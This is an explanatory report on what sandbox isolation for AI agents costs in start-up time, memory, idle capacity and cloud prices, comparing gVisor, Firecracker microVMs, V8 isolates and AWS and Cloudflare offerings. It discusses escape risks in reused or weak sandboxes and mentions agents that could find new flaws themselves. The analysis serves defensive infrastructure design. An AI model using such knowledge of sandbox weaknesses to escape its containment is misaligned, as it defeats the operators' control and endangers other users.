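Suppose the script that charts the sales spreadsheet uses pandas to group the rows and seaborn to draw the chart. Sivaraman and colleagues describe a 32-megabyte snapshot that contains pandas and three other common packages but not seaborn, which takes 0.3 seconds to import. The model predicts

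0.32 + 0.0031 × 32 + 0.3 = 0.72 seconds

Adding seaborn to the snapshot would save 0.3 seconds for each script that uses it but slow down every other script started from that snapshot. If seaborn took up 20 megabytes (an invented figure), every restore would take 0.062 seconds longer. Adding it would then save time overall if more than about 21% of the scripts used it (0.062 ÷ 0.3).

A wrong guess can add a long delay. In one of the paper's examples, a snapshot without the machine-learning package PyTorch restored in 0.44 seconds, but importing PyTorch from disk then took 14.8 seconds.

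*Readie* compares ways of preparing a sandbox while keeping the isolation boundary the same. Sivaraman and colleagues ran 1,535 test scripts, each in a new gVisor container, which provides stronger isolation than an ordinary container, although the paper describes its security as "container-level isolation". Start-up averaged about 17 seconds when the sandbox installed packages on demand, 4.9 seconds with one large shared image and 0.8 seconds with Readie's snapshots. Using snapshots instead of on-demand installation therefore saved about 16 seconds without weakening the boundary. In the start-up tests above, replacing gVisor with an ordinary container saved about a tenth of a second.

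The isolation boundary can also slow package imports. Python opens many small files when it imports a package, and gVisor handles file operations slowly. Young and colleagues found in 2019 that imports usually took two to four times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container when the files were stored outside the sandbox. When the files were in gVisor's own in-memory storage, imports were sometimes faster than in the container. gVisor may therefore account for some of the import time in *Readie*. A snapshot removes that delay too, because the packages are already in memory.

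When sandboxes are slow to prepare, operators have more reason to reuse them than to choose a weaker boundary. Reusing a microVM that already has the right packages saves the next task several seconds, while switching to a new container without them saves almost nothing. Readie creates a new sandbox for each unrelated script and destroys it afterward, but it can also keep one running so that later scripts in the same session can reuse its packages and variables. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that some earlier systems went further and let different requests share live memory, which can weaken the isolation between them.

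### Whole tasks

Faster sandbox preparation matters less when a task involves a lot of other work. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded an agent's code on 1,084 data-analysis tasks, then ran the same code in Readie and in the benchmarks' own sandboxes. Readie cut total preparation time from 1.23 to 0.14 hours, but total running time fell only from 4.40 to 3.35 hours. Those totals exclude the time an agent spends waiting for its model, which would make the relative saving smaller.

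Coding agents spend more of their time on preparation. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software-engineering tasks, each in its own container on one 24-core machine. Preparing the container and starting the agent took 31–48% of total task time, excluding the image download. The model's reasoning took 40–45%, and the agent's commands took the rest. The tasks averaged 5 to 11 minutes, so preparation took well over a minute.

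Most of the delay came from one step in setting up ordinary containers, so this is weaker evidence that isolation in general slows agents down than it first appears. Podman, the program that ran the containers, had to change the ownership of the files in each image so that user accounts inside the container corresponded to different accounts on the host. This security measure takes longer for larger images, and these were large, from 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes. Ordinary containers are also one of the weaker boundaries, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test a stronger one. A microVM that added two seconds to a five-minute task would lengthen it by less than 1%.

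*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a stronger boundary on whole tasks. It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor hides from the host. In the baseline, the agent and the software that enforces its permissions share one of these machines. Airlock puts them in separate machines, so an agent that takes over its own machine still can't change its permissions. The experiment therefore measures the slowdown from adding a second strong boundary, not the difference between a sandbox and no sandbox.

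The agent, OpenClaw, attempted 12 tasks six times in each arrangement. Timing ran from when the researchers submitted the task, after setup had finished, until OpenClaw responded. The average times, in seconds, were as follows.

| | One virtual machine | Two (Airlock) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Waiting for remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Work on the local machine | 15.5 | 20.7 |
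| **Whole task** | **85.7** | **91.4** |

Local work took 33% longer with Airlock, but the whole task took only 7% longer because the model accounted for most of the time. The 7% is a rough estimate, since an agent doesn't take the same steps in every run. Tasks that mainly used the disk even finished 4% sooner, apparently because the agent happened to need fewer steps. Local time per step is a steadier measure, and it rose by 28%. Abdollahi and colleagues ran the test on a development board and expect less overhead on production hardware.

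The share would grow if models became faster. If the model's time were halved in both arrangements and nothing else changed, Airlock would lengthen the average task by about 11%. Users could then start to notice a boundary they don't notice today, even if it got no slower.

The closest thing to a measurement of gVisor's overhead on working agents is in *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), which describes the defenses for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds each time an agent opened a network connection and made sequential file reads about 20–40% slower. A response from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so the connection delay was at most 1% of that time. Maiti considers the slower reads unimportant because these agents don't need to read files while calling the model. The figures are approximate, and Maiti doesn't explain how the company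 measured them.

That reasoning doesn't apply to every agent. The *Performance Guide* explains that gVisor adds no delay to pure computation, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. It does delay system calls, such as those that open files. In the test by Young and colleagues, opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 518 microseconds in gVisor and 2.4 microseconds in an ordinary container. That is 216 times as long, but a difference of only about half a millisecond. It would barely slow a script that opens one spreadsheet and then calculates for a second, but would add about five seconds to the run of a build tool that opens 10,000 files.

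Those figures are from 2019, and *Releasing Systrap* (2023) has since introduced a faster way for gVisor to intercept system calls. Even before that, the Chinese company Ant Group found that switching into gVisor to handle system calls took only 2–3% of processor samples in most of its applications (gVisor, 2021). The 2019 ratios therefore probably overstate the current delay, though it is still most likely to be noticeable when an agent works with many small files.

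A stricter sandbox can also slow an agent down by breaking its tools. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding test cases. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After Tencent's engineers fixed faults in gVisor, its pass rate rose to 86.91%. One fault had made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core in gVisor, compared with almost none in an ordinary container.

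Tan and colleagues measured correctness, not speed, but the tmux case shows that some of the slowness people blame on isolation comes from fixable bugs. Tencent contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor, so other teams can now adopt it with less trouble.

The whole-task results are compatible because they measure different things. *AgentCgroup* counts all the preparation, most of which a container also needs. *Airlock* excludes preparation and measures the time a second boundary adds. Maiti counts only the extra delay on individual operations. The boundary's share is small in both studies that measure it separately. A team that sees its agents spend a third of their time on setup could easily blame the sandbox for delays that come from large images, and might then choose a weaker boundary and gain very little.

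### Short scripts that run many times

The case for lighter tools is strongest when tasks are very short. Wang and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds, and that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. When they timed a command that only prints a word, their policy sandbox, Sandlock, added about 5 milliseconds, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish.

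They also list approximate start-up times of 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker when it runs without administrator rights. With those figures, a 50-millisecond script would take about 55 milliseconds in Sandlock, 150 in Firecracker and 350 in Docker. Speeding up the script could not close the gap, because start-up alone takes longer in Firecracker or Docker than the whole run in Sandlock. A thousand runs, one after another and each in a new sandbox, would take 55 seconds in Sandlock, two and a half minutes in Firecracker and almost six minutes in Docker.

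In this list, the microVM starts faster than the container. The figures don't all cover the same work, as shown by the tests that put Firecracker at one or two seconds. Still, they suggest that a team under pressure to start sandboxes quickly won't necessarily choose containers. It might choose a restored microVM or go past containers to a policy sandbox.

The argument also depends on starting a new sandbox for every command. If an agent keeps one sandbox for a whole task, the sandbox starts only once, and even a two-second start is a small fraction of several minutes of work. The commands can affect each other, but they belong to the same task and usually need each other's files anyway. Reuse becomes dangerous when an operator keeps the same sandbox for the next task or the next user.

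Most agents also consult the model between commands. If a response takes between 500 and 3,000 milliseconds, as Maiti reports, then starting a new Firecracker microVM for each 50-millisecond command would lengthen each step by about 3% to 18%. A user working alongside the agent might notice the delay at the upper end. Start-up takes up most of the run time only when commands run without model calls between them, for example when an agent writes one script and then applies it separately to thousands of files. For such jobs, Sandlock can load a program once and then make about 1,900 confined copies of it per second.

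Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for a developer's own machine, where setting up containers is a nuisance and the user may not have administrator rights. They don't recommend it for services that run hostile code from many customers, and say a microVM "remains the right answer" there.

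## What isolation costs in memory, idle time and processor capacity

A sandbox takes up memory until the task ends, and an agent spends much of the task waiting for its model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) found that tools ran for 13% to 48% of a task's total time, depending on the agent and the kind of task. An operator who could stop paying for idle sandboxes might cut the bill by more than half, whereas a faster start saves a second or two per task.

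Idle time costs money whether isolation is strong or weak. It gives operators a reason to weaken isolation only if idle capacity costs more under strong isolation, or if the cheapest way to use that capacity is to let several tasks or users share a sandbox.

### Idle processors and idle memory

Park and colleagues sampled processor and memory use once a second while OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes, worked on public benchmark tasks. The sandboxes' processors were idle more than 80% of the time and their memory more than 50%. During tool calls, idleness fell below 20% for both. Samples from more than 100 sandboxes on Ant Group's cluster showed similar bursts of use. The benchmark tests used Docker containers, so the idleness comes from the way agents work, not from microVMs.

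An operator can easily reassign idle processor time, because the kernel can switch to another sandbox's work in a fraction of a second. Memory is harder to reassign, because its contents have to be saved elsewhere and restored before the agent needs them. The software company Unique AI gives typical sizes in *Agent Sandboxes*, a guide for customers who host its agents. Each sandbox reserves half a virtual processor (vCPU), the unit in which cloud companies rent out processor capacity, and can use up to two when busy. It always gets 4 GiB of memory. About six sandboxes fit on a machine with 8 vCPUs and 32 GiB. They reserve 3 of the 8 vCPUs but 24 of the 32 GiB, so memory runs out well before processor capacity.

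Unique AI also recommends a warm pool half as large as the expected number of simultaneous users. For 100 users, that means 150 sandboxes on 25 machines, compared with 17 machines without the pool. Hiding slow starts from users can therefore be expensive, because the operator pays for the spare sandboxes.

### Getting memory back from a microVM

When a program in an ordinary container exits, the host's kernel gets its memory back at once. A microVM has its own kernel, so memory freed by a program inside it returns to that kernel, and the host may keep the physical memory assigned to the microVM. Wu and colleagues designed Tide to recover this memory.

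Their microVMs contain the agent's harness, the program that assembles the model's context, sends requests to the model and runs the tools it calls. The harness needs its memory for the whole task, but a tool needs memory only while it runs. In the spreadsheet example, memory use inside the microVM would jump when the Python script loaded the file and fall when the script exited, but memory use on the host would stay at the higher level.

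The host has trouble reclaiming this memory because it has no information about what the memory contains. It can detect which parts the microVM hasn't used recently, but these include both the leftovers of a finished tool, which are no longer needed, and the memory of a waiting harness, which will be needed as soon as the model responds. Moving all of it to disk wastes writes on the leftovers and may delay the harness.

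Shrinking the whole microVM isn't safe either. The model picks its next tool during the task, so nobody knows in advance how much memory that tool will need, and a microVM with too little can stall or fail. Finally, hosts manage memory fastest in 2-megabyte blocks, and a single block often holds data from both the harness and a tool. Freeing part of a block means splitting it, which slows access to the rest.

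Tide puts the harness and each tool call in separate regions made of whole blocks. A small helper program passes on the harness's model requests and starts its tools, so it can detect when each wait begins and when each tool exits. When a tool exits, the host discards that tool's region. If the harness waits longer than a short grace period, the host moves the harness's region to disk and starts bringing it back when the model finishes reasoning.

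Wu and colleagues tested Tide by replaying recorded runs of six tasks, one run per task for each of three harnesses. Total memory use over the run fell by 45% with OpenCode, 41% with OpenClaude and 34% with Codex, while run time rose by 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% respectively. The same host could run 1.5 to 1.8 times as many agents if this were all the memory a microVM used, but the real gain would be smaller because the figures leave out memory already in use when each run began.

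Most of Tide's saving probably has little to do with microVMs. Wu and colleagues also tested HyperAlloc, an earlier system that returns only memory the microVM's programs have already freed. It stayed within 3% of the baseline because the tools in these tasks used little memory. Nearly all of Tide's saving must therefore have come from moving waiting harnesses to disk, and a harness in a container would also keep its memory while waiting. Tools that load large files would leave more freed memory in the microVM, so the extra memory a microVM takes up could be greater for data analysis than for these six tasks.

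### Why suspending a sandbox can cost more than running it

An operator can also save the whole sandbox as a snapshot, shut it down and restore it when the agent needs it again. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began renting out Firecracker microVMs that work this way, under the name Lambda MicroVMs. AWS's launch announcement, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, describes a microVM that pauses when its user steps away and resumes with its memory and files intact. During the pause, the customer pays for storage but not for processors or memory. In its guide to the service, AWS lists "waiting for AI" among the idle periods when pausing is useful.

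Park and colleagues estimated the cost of running agents' tool calls in microVMs by applying AWS's list prices to calls they had recorded from agents working on software and command-line tasks. Shutting the sandbox down after every call would cut the cost of processors and memory by 65%, but saving and restoring it each time would raise the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it running.

The current tariff explains the result. In its US East region, AWS charges $0.0000277 per second for each vCPU and $0.00000367 per second for each gigabyte of memory. A sandbox with 2 vCPUs and 4 GB therefore costs

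2 × $0.0000277 + 4 × $0.00000367 = $0.00007 per second

or 4.2 cents for ten minutes. Writing a snapshot costs $0.0038 per gigabyte, and reading it back costs $0.00155. If the snapshot is as large as the sandbox's memory, as in AWS's own examples, one pause costs

4 × ($0.0038 + $0.00155) = $0.0214

or 2.1 cents, which would pay for about 305 seconds of running. Suspending the sandbox therefore saves money only if it would otherwise sit idle for more than about five minutes. The threshold is the same for every size of sandbox, because AWS ties the number of vCPUs to the amount of memory. A smaller snapshot would lower it.

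Model responses usually take seconds. Leaving a sandbox idle for ten seconds costs 0.07 cents, and suspending it for that wait costs about 30 times as much. The table shows the cost, in cents, of a ten-minute task with nine tool calls. The number of calls was chosen to match the ratio that Park and colleagues found.

| | Left running | Suspended after every call |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and memory | 4.2 | 1.5 |
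| Saving and restoring | 0 | 19.3 |
| **Total** | **4.2** | **20.7** |

A customer who can't predict how long a wait will last can leave the sandbox idle for five minutes and then suspend it. The snapshot costs about as much as those five idle minutes, so the customer pays at most about twice what they would have paid if they had known the length of the wait.

Suspension works much better when people take breaks. In one of AWS's pricing examples, 100 developers each use a sandbox for 2.5 hours of an eight-hour day and suspend it six times, for an average of 55 minutes each time. Their monthly bill is $1,241. Leaving the sandboxes running through the breaks would raise it to about $2,500 at the same rates.

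Park and colleagues estimate that an ideal system could cut the cost of a sandbox to a third. This roughly matches the 65% cut that would be possible if saving and restoring its state were free. AWS's pricing already allows part of this reduction without snapshots. The customer pays for a baseline at all times and for extra capacity, up to four times the baseline, only while the sandbox uses it. With a baseline of 1 vCPU and 2 GB, a sandbox that needed twice as much for a fifth of a ten-minute task would cost 2.5 cents, compared with 4.2 cents if the customer paid for the doubled capacity throughout. This works only if the agent can get by with 2 GB while it waits.

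None of these methods requires a weaker boundary. AWS's prices also give customers little reason to reuse a microVM for an unrelated task. In another of its examples, a company runs 10,000 ten-minute jobs a month, each in a new microVM that starts from a 2-gigabyte snapshot. Each job costs 11.2 cents, including 0.3 cents for the start, so reusing the microVMs would save less than 3%. A team that reuses them is probably doing it for speed.

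### What a ten-minute task costs elsewhere

Prices vary by region. Iwata (2026) lists the launch prices for Tokyo in *AWS Lambda MicroVMs for validating untrusted code in a sandbox environment*. The same ten minutes cost 4.9 cents there before snapshots, and one save and restore added 2.6 cents.

Prices vary much more between providers. Northflank, a smaller cloud platform, advertises sandboxes at $0.01667 per vCPU-hour and $0.00833 per gigabyte-hour. At those rates, ten minutes with 2 vCPUs and 4 GB of memory costs 1.1 cents, about a quarter of AWS's price. Northflank also uses microVMs, through Kata Containers.

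A team could instead rent a whole machine and run ordinary containers or gVisor, which is free software, on it. AWS charges $0.1632 an hour for a machine with 4 vCPUs and 16 GB of memory. Half of that machine, with 2 vCPUs and 8 GB, costs 1.4 cents for ten minutes, a third of the price of a Lambda MicroVM with 2 vCPUs and 4 GB. But the team would have to manage the machine and keep it busy. If it were only a third full on average, each sandbox would cost as much as the microVM.

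A team that moved from Lambda MicroVMs to its own containers could cut its bill by two-thirds, but most of the saving wouldn't come from weaker isolation, because Northflank's microVMs cost less than AWS's bare machine. Customers of Lambda MicroVMs also pay AWS to manage the machines and keep capacity ready. A team that overlooked this could wrongly conclude that strong isolation is expensive.

The saving matters more when a team pays less for its model. Suppose the model fees for a ten-minute task come to $1. Moving from Lambda MicroVMs to containers on a full machine saves 2.8 cents, or under 3% of the total. If a cheaper model did the task for 5 cents, the same move would save about 31%. Sandbox costs will therefore put more pressure on services if model prices fall. The saving also grows with volume, reaching $28,000 a month at a million tasks a month.

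### Nitro Sandboxes and simultaneous multithreading

Since November 2026, AWS has offered stronger container isolation at no separate charge. The feature gives each container on a rented machine its own small virtual machine and kernel (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*). Customers still pay for the rented machine, which supplies the virtual machines' processors and memory, and for some management services if they use them.

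Nitro Sandboxes also remove a technical obstacle. Rented cloud machines are usually virtual machines themselves, and Northflank notes that most don't expose the processor features microVMs need. A team on such a machine may have had to choose between containers and gVisor. Nitro Sandboxes run beside the rented machine instead of inside it, and AWS claims programs in them run at close to full speed.

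Isolation also limits capacity. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports three limits from AWS's documentation. A machine can run at most five sandboxes per vCPU, sandboxes can't use graphics processors directly, and they get half the compute on machines that use simultaneous multithreading.

The first limit matters only for small sandboxes. It allows a machine with 4 vCPUs and 16 GB of memory to run at most 20 sandboxes, but if each needed 4 GB, as Unique AI's do, only four or fewer would fit in memory anyway. Some agents need far less. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the containers in which coding agents ran their commands and found that average peak memory ranged from 9 to 156 MB across three benchmarks. Even at 156 MB, about 100 containers would fit in 16 GB, five times as many as AWS's limit allows. Because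 of the limit, an operator running many small coding sandboxes could pay several times as much for each one, although AWS charges nothing for the isolation itself.

The second limit rules out Nitro Sandboxes for agents that train models or do other work on a graphics processor. Northflank explains that Firecracker deliberately omits direct access to graphics processors to give an attacker less to exploit. Teams that need both a graphics processor and a virtual machine have to use software other than Firecracker.

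Simultaneous multithreading lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. The second stream can use parts of the core that a single stream often leaves unused, for example while waiting for data from memory. The core appears to the operating system as two processors, which a cloud company can rent out as two vCPUs. According to VMware, the performance gain from the second stream ranges from slight to significant, whereas a second core can roughly double performance.

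The two streams share the core's fastest caches, which hold recently used data. A hostile program in one stream can time its own memory accesses to learn which data the other has pushed out of the cache. With enough measurements, it may be able to infer a secret such as an encryption key. This side-channel attack doesn't breach the kernel or the virtual machine, so a stronger software boundary doesn't necessarily stop it. VMware also warns that some processors have a specific vulnerability when the feature is on.

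A cloud company can prevent this by giving both streams to the same customer or by leaving one unused. AWS takes the first approach on its ordinary machines, according to its *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*. Where a processor uses simultaneous multithreading, AWS rents out vCPUs in pairs, so two customers never share a core at the same time. Pairing is less practical for a sandbox that needs only one vCPU, because the other vCPU on its core could go to a sandbox with hostile code. This is the most likely reason Nitro Sandboxes get only half the compute on these machines.

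Losing half the vCPUs reduces performance by less than half, because the second stream never added a full core's worth. If it raised a core's output by 25% (an invented figure), losing it would cut total output by 20%. The customer would still pay full price for the machine, so each unit of work would cost 25% more. That increase is larger than most of the whole-task slowdowns in the previous section, but it applies only to some hardware. AWS's own Graviton processors don't use simultaneous multithreading, so customers who choose them avoid the loss. Lambda MicroVMs launched only on processors of the same ARM type, and the prices above are for Graviton.

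### Enough machines for everyone

Small differences in cost per sandbox add up if agents become as common as office software. Cloudflare, which sells a competing service that uses isolates, has estimated that if every knowledge worker in the United States had an agent, there would be 24 million simultaneous sessions. At 25 to 50 sessions per server processor, that would take 500,000 to 1 million processors.

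Cloudflare's final division is right, but its figure of 24 million sessions doesn't follow from its other assumptions. It assumes 100 million workers, with 15% using an agent at any moment, which gives 15 million sessions and 300,000 to 600,000 processors. Reaching 24 million sessions at 15% would take 160 million workers, about as many people as have jobs in the whole country.

The corrected range is still large, and the number of sessions per processor affects it as much as the number of users does. A boundary that cut sessions per processor from 50 to 25 would double the number of processors needed. Memory could be an equally serious constraint, since 50 sessions would need 200 GiB at the 4 GiB per session that Unique AI recommends. Suspending sandboxes during long breaks would reduce the need for both processors and memory.

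A shortage of machines makes idle capacity more expensive than its list price, because an idle sandbox may take up space that a paying customer would use. In *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (Stevens, 2026), Gilad Elyashar of ScaleOps describes shortages that have spread to ordinary processors and memory while capacity that companies have paid for sits unused. ScaleOps sells software to fix that problem, so it has an interest in the claim. But Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* also connects Amazon's campaign against waste to growing demand from AI agents.

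### Sharing a sandbox to save memory

Sharing saves the most when every sandbox would otherwise need its own copy of something large. Choi and colleagues compared agents that answered questions by searching a large document collection, agents that searched the web, and agents that wrote code. Each type of search agent used a single tool container for all requests, including simultaneous ones, while each coding request had its own container.

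The document-search container used up to 98 GB of memory on average, mostly for the index of the collection. The web-search container used about 13 GB, mainly for software libraries, and the coding containers averaged 2 to 73 MB. The test machine had 216 GB, enough for only two copies of the document-search container, so ten simultaneous document-search requests, each in its own container, would have needed five such machines. Ten coding containers would have fitted in less than 1 GB.

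Isolation between requests was therefore strongest where it took the least memory, as the theory predicts. But Choi and colleagues don't say that cost led to the sharing, and differences between the agents' tools are another good explanation. The coding agents could run any command and change files, so their requests would have interfered with one another in a shared container. The document-search agent could only query a fixed function and get back text passages. Its container resembles a database server, which many users can share safely if the software keeps their requests apart.

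Memory use in both search containers grew by roughly 100 GB as the rate rose from 0.5 to 6 requests a second, because each request added its own data. A flaw in the search software could expose one user's data to another, because no container boundary separates them. An operator can limit this risk by sharing only the index and running model-written code in a separate sandbox for each request.

Better scheduling can also relieve pressure on a busy machine without putting more users in one sandbox. When Choi and colleagues limited the number of simultaneous document searches to the number of processor cores, the average request finished 3.2 times as fast. The same rule made coding requests take 2.8 times as long, because waiting added more time than the limit saved, so operators have to choose the scheduling rule to suit the task.

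AWS charges developers extra to keep their end users in separate microVMs in Lambda Functions, its older service for short programs. Lambda reuses microVMs by default, so calls from different end users of the same function can run in the same microVM. A developer can turn on an option that reserves each microVM for one end user, and AWS then charges $0.000167 per gigabyte of memory each time it creates a microVM. The developer pays only to avoid reuse between users, since the microVM boundary stays the same.

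In AWS's example, a platform runs code from 1,000 users and handles 10 million calls a month. If 2% of the calls need a new microVM, separating the users adds $33 to a bill of $335, or about 10%. The charge depends on how often each user returns before Lambda shuts the microVM down. If 20% of calls needed a new one, the charge would be $334, almost doubling the bill. Platforms with many occasional users would therefore pay the most for this separation, which gives them the strongest financial reason to go without it.

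## What cloud and agent platforms chose

Lambda is also the best-documented case of a company replacing its isolation boundary to save money, and the replacement was stronger. When AWS launched the service in 2014, it gave each customer dedicated virtual machines and ran each function in a container inside them, so only functions from the same customer could share a kernel. In the 2018 announcement of *Firecracker*, AWS said that this arrangement had met its security goals but forced compromises in how it ran the service, and that it was time to return to efficiency.

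### Why AWS built Firecracker

The dedicated virtual machines came in fixed sizes, and AWS had trouble filling them efficiently. It couldn't use one customer's spare capacity for another without putting both in the same virtual machine, where only a container would separate them.

Sharing machines between customers saves money because unrelated workloads rarely peak together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workload uses one processor core on average, with a standard deviation of half a core. If its use follows a bell curve, it needs about 2.86 cores to meet its demand 99.99% of the time. A hundred such workloads on separate machines need 286 cores. On one shared machine, they need only 119. Their total use still averages 100 cores, but its standard deviation is only 5 cores because most of the peaks and troughs cancel out. *Firecracker* explains that this only works if the workloads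 are unrelated, and one customer's programs tend to get busy at the same time. AWS therefore had to mix customers, and doing that safely required a strong boundary around each program.

The boundary also had to be small. A server had up to 1 TB of memory and a Lambda function could use as little as 128 MB, so it could take about 8,000 functions to fill a server's memory. AWS initially aimed for isolation to use no more than 10% of memory and processor capacity. QEMU, the usual program for running virtual machines on Linux, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and could emulate over 40 devices. AWS wrote Firecracker in about 50,000 lines, with a handful of devices. Each microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory, which is about 4% of the smallest function's 128 MB.

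AWS considered lighter boundaries for Lambda and rejected them. A container is safe for strangers' code only if it blocks many system calls, and blocking them breaks programs. A typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different calls. Isolates couldn't run the arbitrary Linux programs that Lambda's customers upload, and they gave less protection against side-channel attacks. AWS designed Firecracker on the assumption that customers' code is malicious, and also required that it let AWS safely promise customers more capacity than a machine has.

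AWS gave up some capacity when it moved to Firecracker. To prevent side-channel attacks, it disabled simultaneous multithreading, which the old machines had used.

AWS Lambda cut costs by reusing each microVM for later calls to the same function. This keeps AWS's customers isolated from one another. But if an agent company runs all its users' scripts through one function, those users aren't isolated from one another unless the company pays extra for it.

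### Google's two boundaries

Google also requires a strong boundary when several customers share a machine. According to Google Cloud's *gVisor*, the company built gVisor into its serverless services, which run customers' programs on demand. gVisor is optional on Google's service for Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across a group of machines. A Kubernetes cluster usually belongs to one customer, so an escape there would mostly harm the customer who chose not to use gVisor.

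Cloud Run, a serverless service, offers both gVisor and microVMs. According to Google Cloud's *Select an execution environment for services*, gVisor offers fast cold starts, while microVMs offer full Linux compatibility and faster processors and networking. Google Cloud adds a layer equivalent to a separate virtual machine in both cases, so a customer who picks the faster start keeps hardware isolation.

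Google Cloud acknowledges that the boundary between containers in a customer's Cloud Run instance, the unit that the service starts and stops, is weaker than the boundary around the instance. Its new sandboxes for AI-written code also run inside the existing instance and share its processor and memory, so the customer doesn't need a second instance. By default, sandboxed code has no outgoing network access and can't read the parent program's secrets. But customers have to turn the sandboxes on, according to Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run*.

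gVisor has spread slowly outside the largest companies, and Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, partly blame performance. Google, Ant Group and Modal run modified Linux kernels that make gVisor significantly faster. Other users often find that it slows down programs that read and write a lot of data. Linux's maintainers declined the modifications because gVisor belonged entirely to Google. As a result, the same boundary has been slower for small companies than for large ones. Perot and Chen also complain that auditors and regulators often treat virtualization as a synonym for security, which could lead a company to choose microVMs just to satisfy a checklist.

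Perot and Chen say that only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general-purpose computing on gVisor. That leaves out Amazon and Microsoft. They think the other large cloud companies were probably wary of a project that Google controlled, since customers were already installing gVisor on those clouds themselves. Perot and Chen develop gVisor, so they have an interest in that explanation. If they are right, Microsoft's decision not to sell gVisor had more to do with Google's control of the project than with the cost of isolation. Google is now donating gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also oversees Kubernetes.

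### Cloudflare's disposable isolates

Cloudflare made the opposite choice for Workers, its service for running customers' small programs. Workers has used V8 isolates since its launch eight years ago. In March 2026, Cloudflare opened a version for agents, Dynamic Workers, to all paying Workers customers.

*Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, by Varda, Pai and Gupta, describes agents that write code to use their tools. For example, a user might ask for a summary of Alice's recent messages in a chat room. The agent writes a short function that fetches the last 1,000 messages and returns only Alice's to the model. The surrounding program starts a new isolate for this function, gives it access to that chat room, blocks its internet access and discards it afterward.

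An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory. Cloudflare estimates that isolates start about 100 times as fast as containers and use a tenth to a hundredth of the memory. Varda and colleagues argue that containers are too heavy if every consumer has an agent that writes code. Developers will probably keep containers running to avoid the startup delay, and then "may be tempted to reuse existing containers for multiple tasks", which weakens security. An isolate takes so little time and memory to create that a developer can use a new one for every snippet of code.

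Cloudflare has a commercial interest in its argument, but the argument is consistent with the start-up tests in *Readie*. In those tests, sandboxes were slow to prepare, which gave operators more reason to reuse a sandbox than to weaken its isolation boundary.

The main drawback of Dynamic Workers is that the agent should write JavaScript, because Python loads and runs more slowly there. Varda and colleagues reply that models, unlike human programmers, have no trouble switching languages. Dynamic Workers are enough for filtering messages, but a coding agent that has to install system packages and run a project's tests needs a fuller operating system, and Cloudflare sells containers for that.

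Varda and colleagues also admit that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Google's Chrome browser uses V8 too, and it puts websites in separate processes for this reason. Cloudflare relies on other defenses:

- It installs V8 security patches within hours, faster than Chrome does.
- It surrounds the isolates with a second sandbox and separates customers according to how risky they appear.
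- It uses memory protection keys, a processor feature that restricts which regions of memory a piece of code can access, to strengthen V8's own sandbox.
- It has developed defenses against Spectre, a family of side-channel attacks that exploit how processors guess which instructions come next.
- It scans code for malicious patterns, then blocks suspicious code or adds more sandboxing.

Fast patching protects against reported flaws, but not against one that only the attacker knows. In that case, the other layers have to stop the attack, and Cloudflare gives no figures for how often they would. Even so, a carefully maintained isolate could be safer than an outdated microVM like the one in Arrakis.

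### A fresh weak sandbox or a reused strong one

Cloudflare's argument raises the question of whether a new isolate for every task is safer than a microVM that handles many tasks. A hostile task in a fresh isolate can harm other users only by exploiting a flaw, but it may then reach every customer on the machine. In a reused microVM, a hostile task doesn't need a flaw to alter files that later tasks load, but the damage stays inside that microVM.

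Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape from an isolate exposes 1,000 other tasks, and that each microVM handles 11 tasks before the operator deletes it. If the hostile task is equally likely to come at any point, five tasks follow it on average. Ignoring escapes from the microVM, fresh isolates expose fewer tasks if the hostile task's chance of escaping is below

5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%

If the microVM handled 101 tasks, 50 would follow on average and the threshold would be 5%.

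Most prompt injections and malicious packages come from people without an unpublished V8 exploit, so fresh isolates are probably safer against everyday attacks. An attacker who has such an exploit will almost certainly exceed either threshold, so a reused microVM is the better choice against them. The microVM is also better for containing agents that can find new flaws by themselves.

Operators rarely have to choose between these two, though, because they can restore a new microVM from a clean snapshot for each task. Isolates and microVMs are also close in price. Cloudflare plans to charge 0.2 cents for each new piece of code loaded in a day, plus fees for processor time and calls, though it waived the loading fee during the beta period. AWS charges about 0.3 cents to start a microVM from a 2-gigabyte snapshot. For a million one-off tasks, Cloudflare's loading fees would come to $2,000 and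 AWS's starting fees to $3,100. The large advantage of isolates is therefore in speed and memory.

### Docker's move to microVMs

Docker, the company that popularized containers, runs coding agents in microVMs. *Why MicroVMs* (Docker, 2026) explains that these agents often need to build and run their own containers. Doing that inside a container requires elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation. In Docker Sandboxes, each agent session gets its own microVM with a private copy of Docker's engine, so the agent can start containers without using the host's engine.

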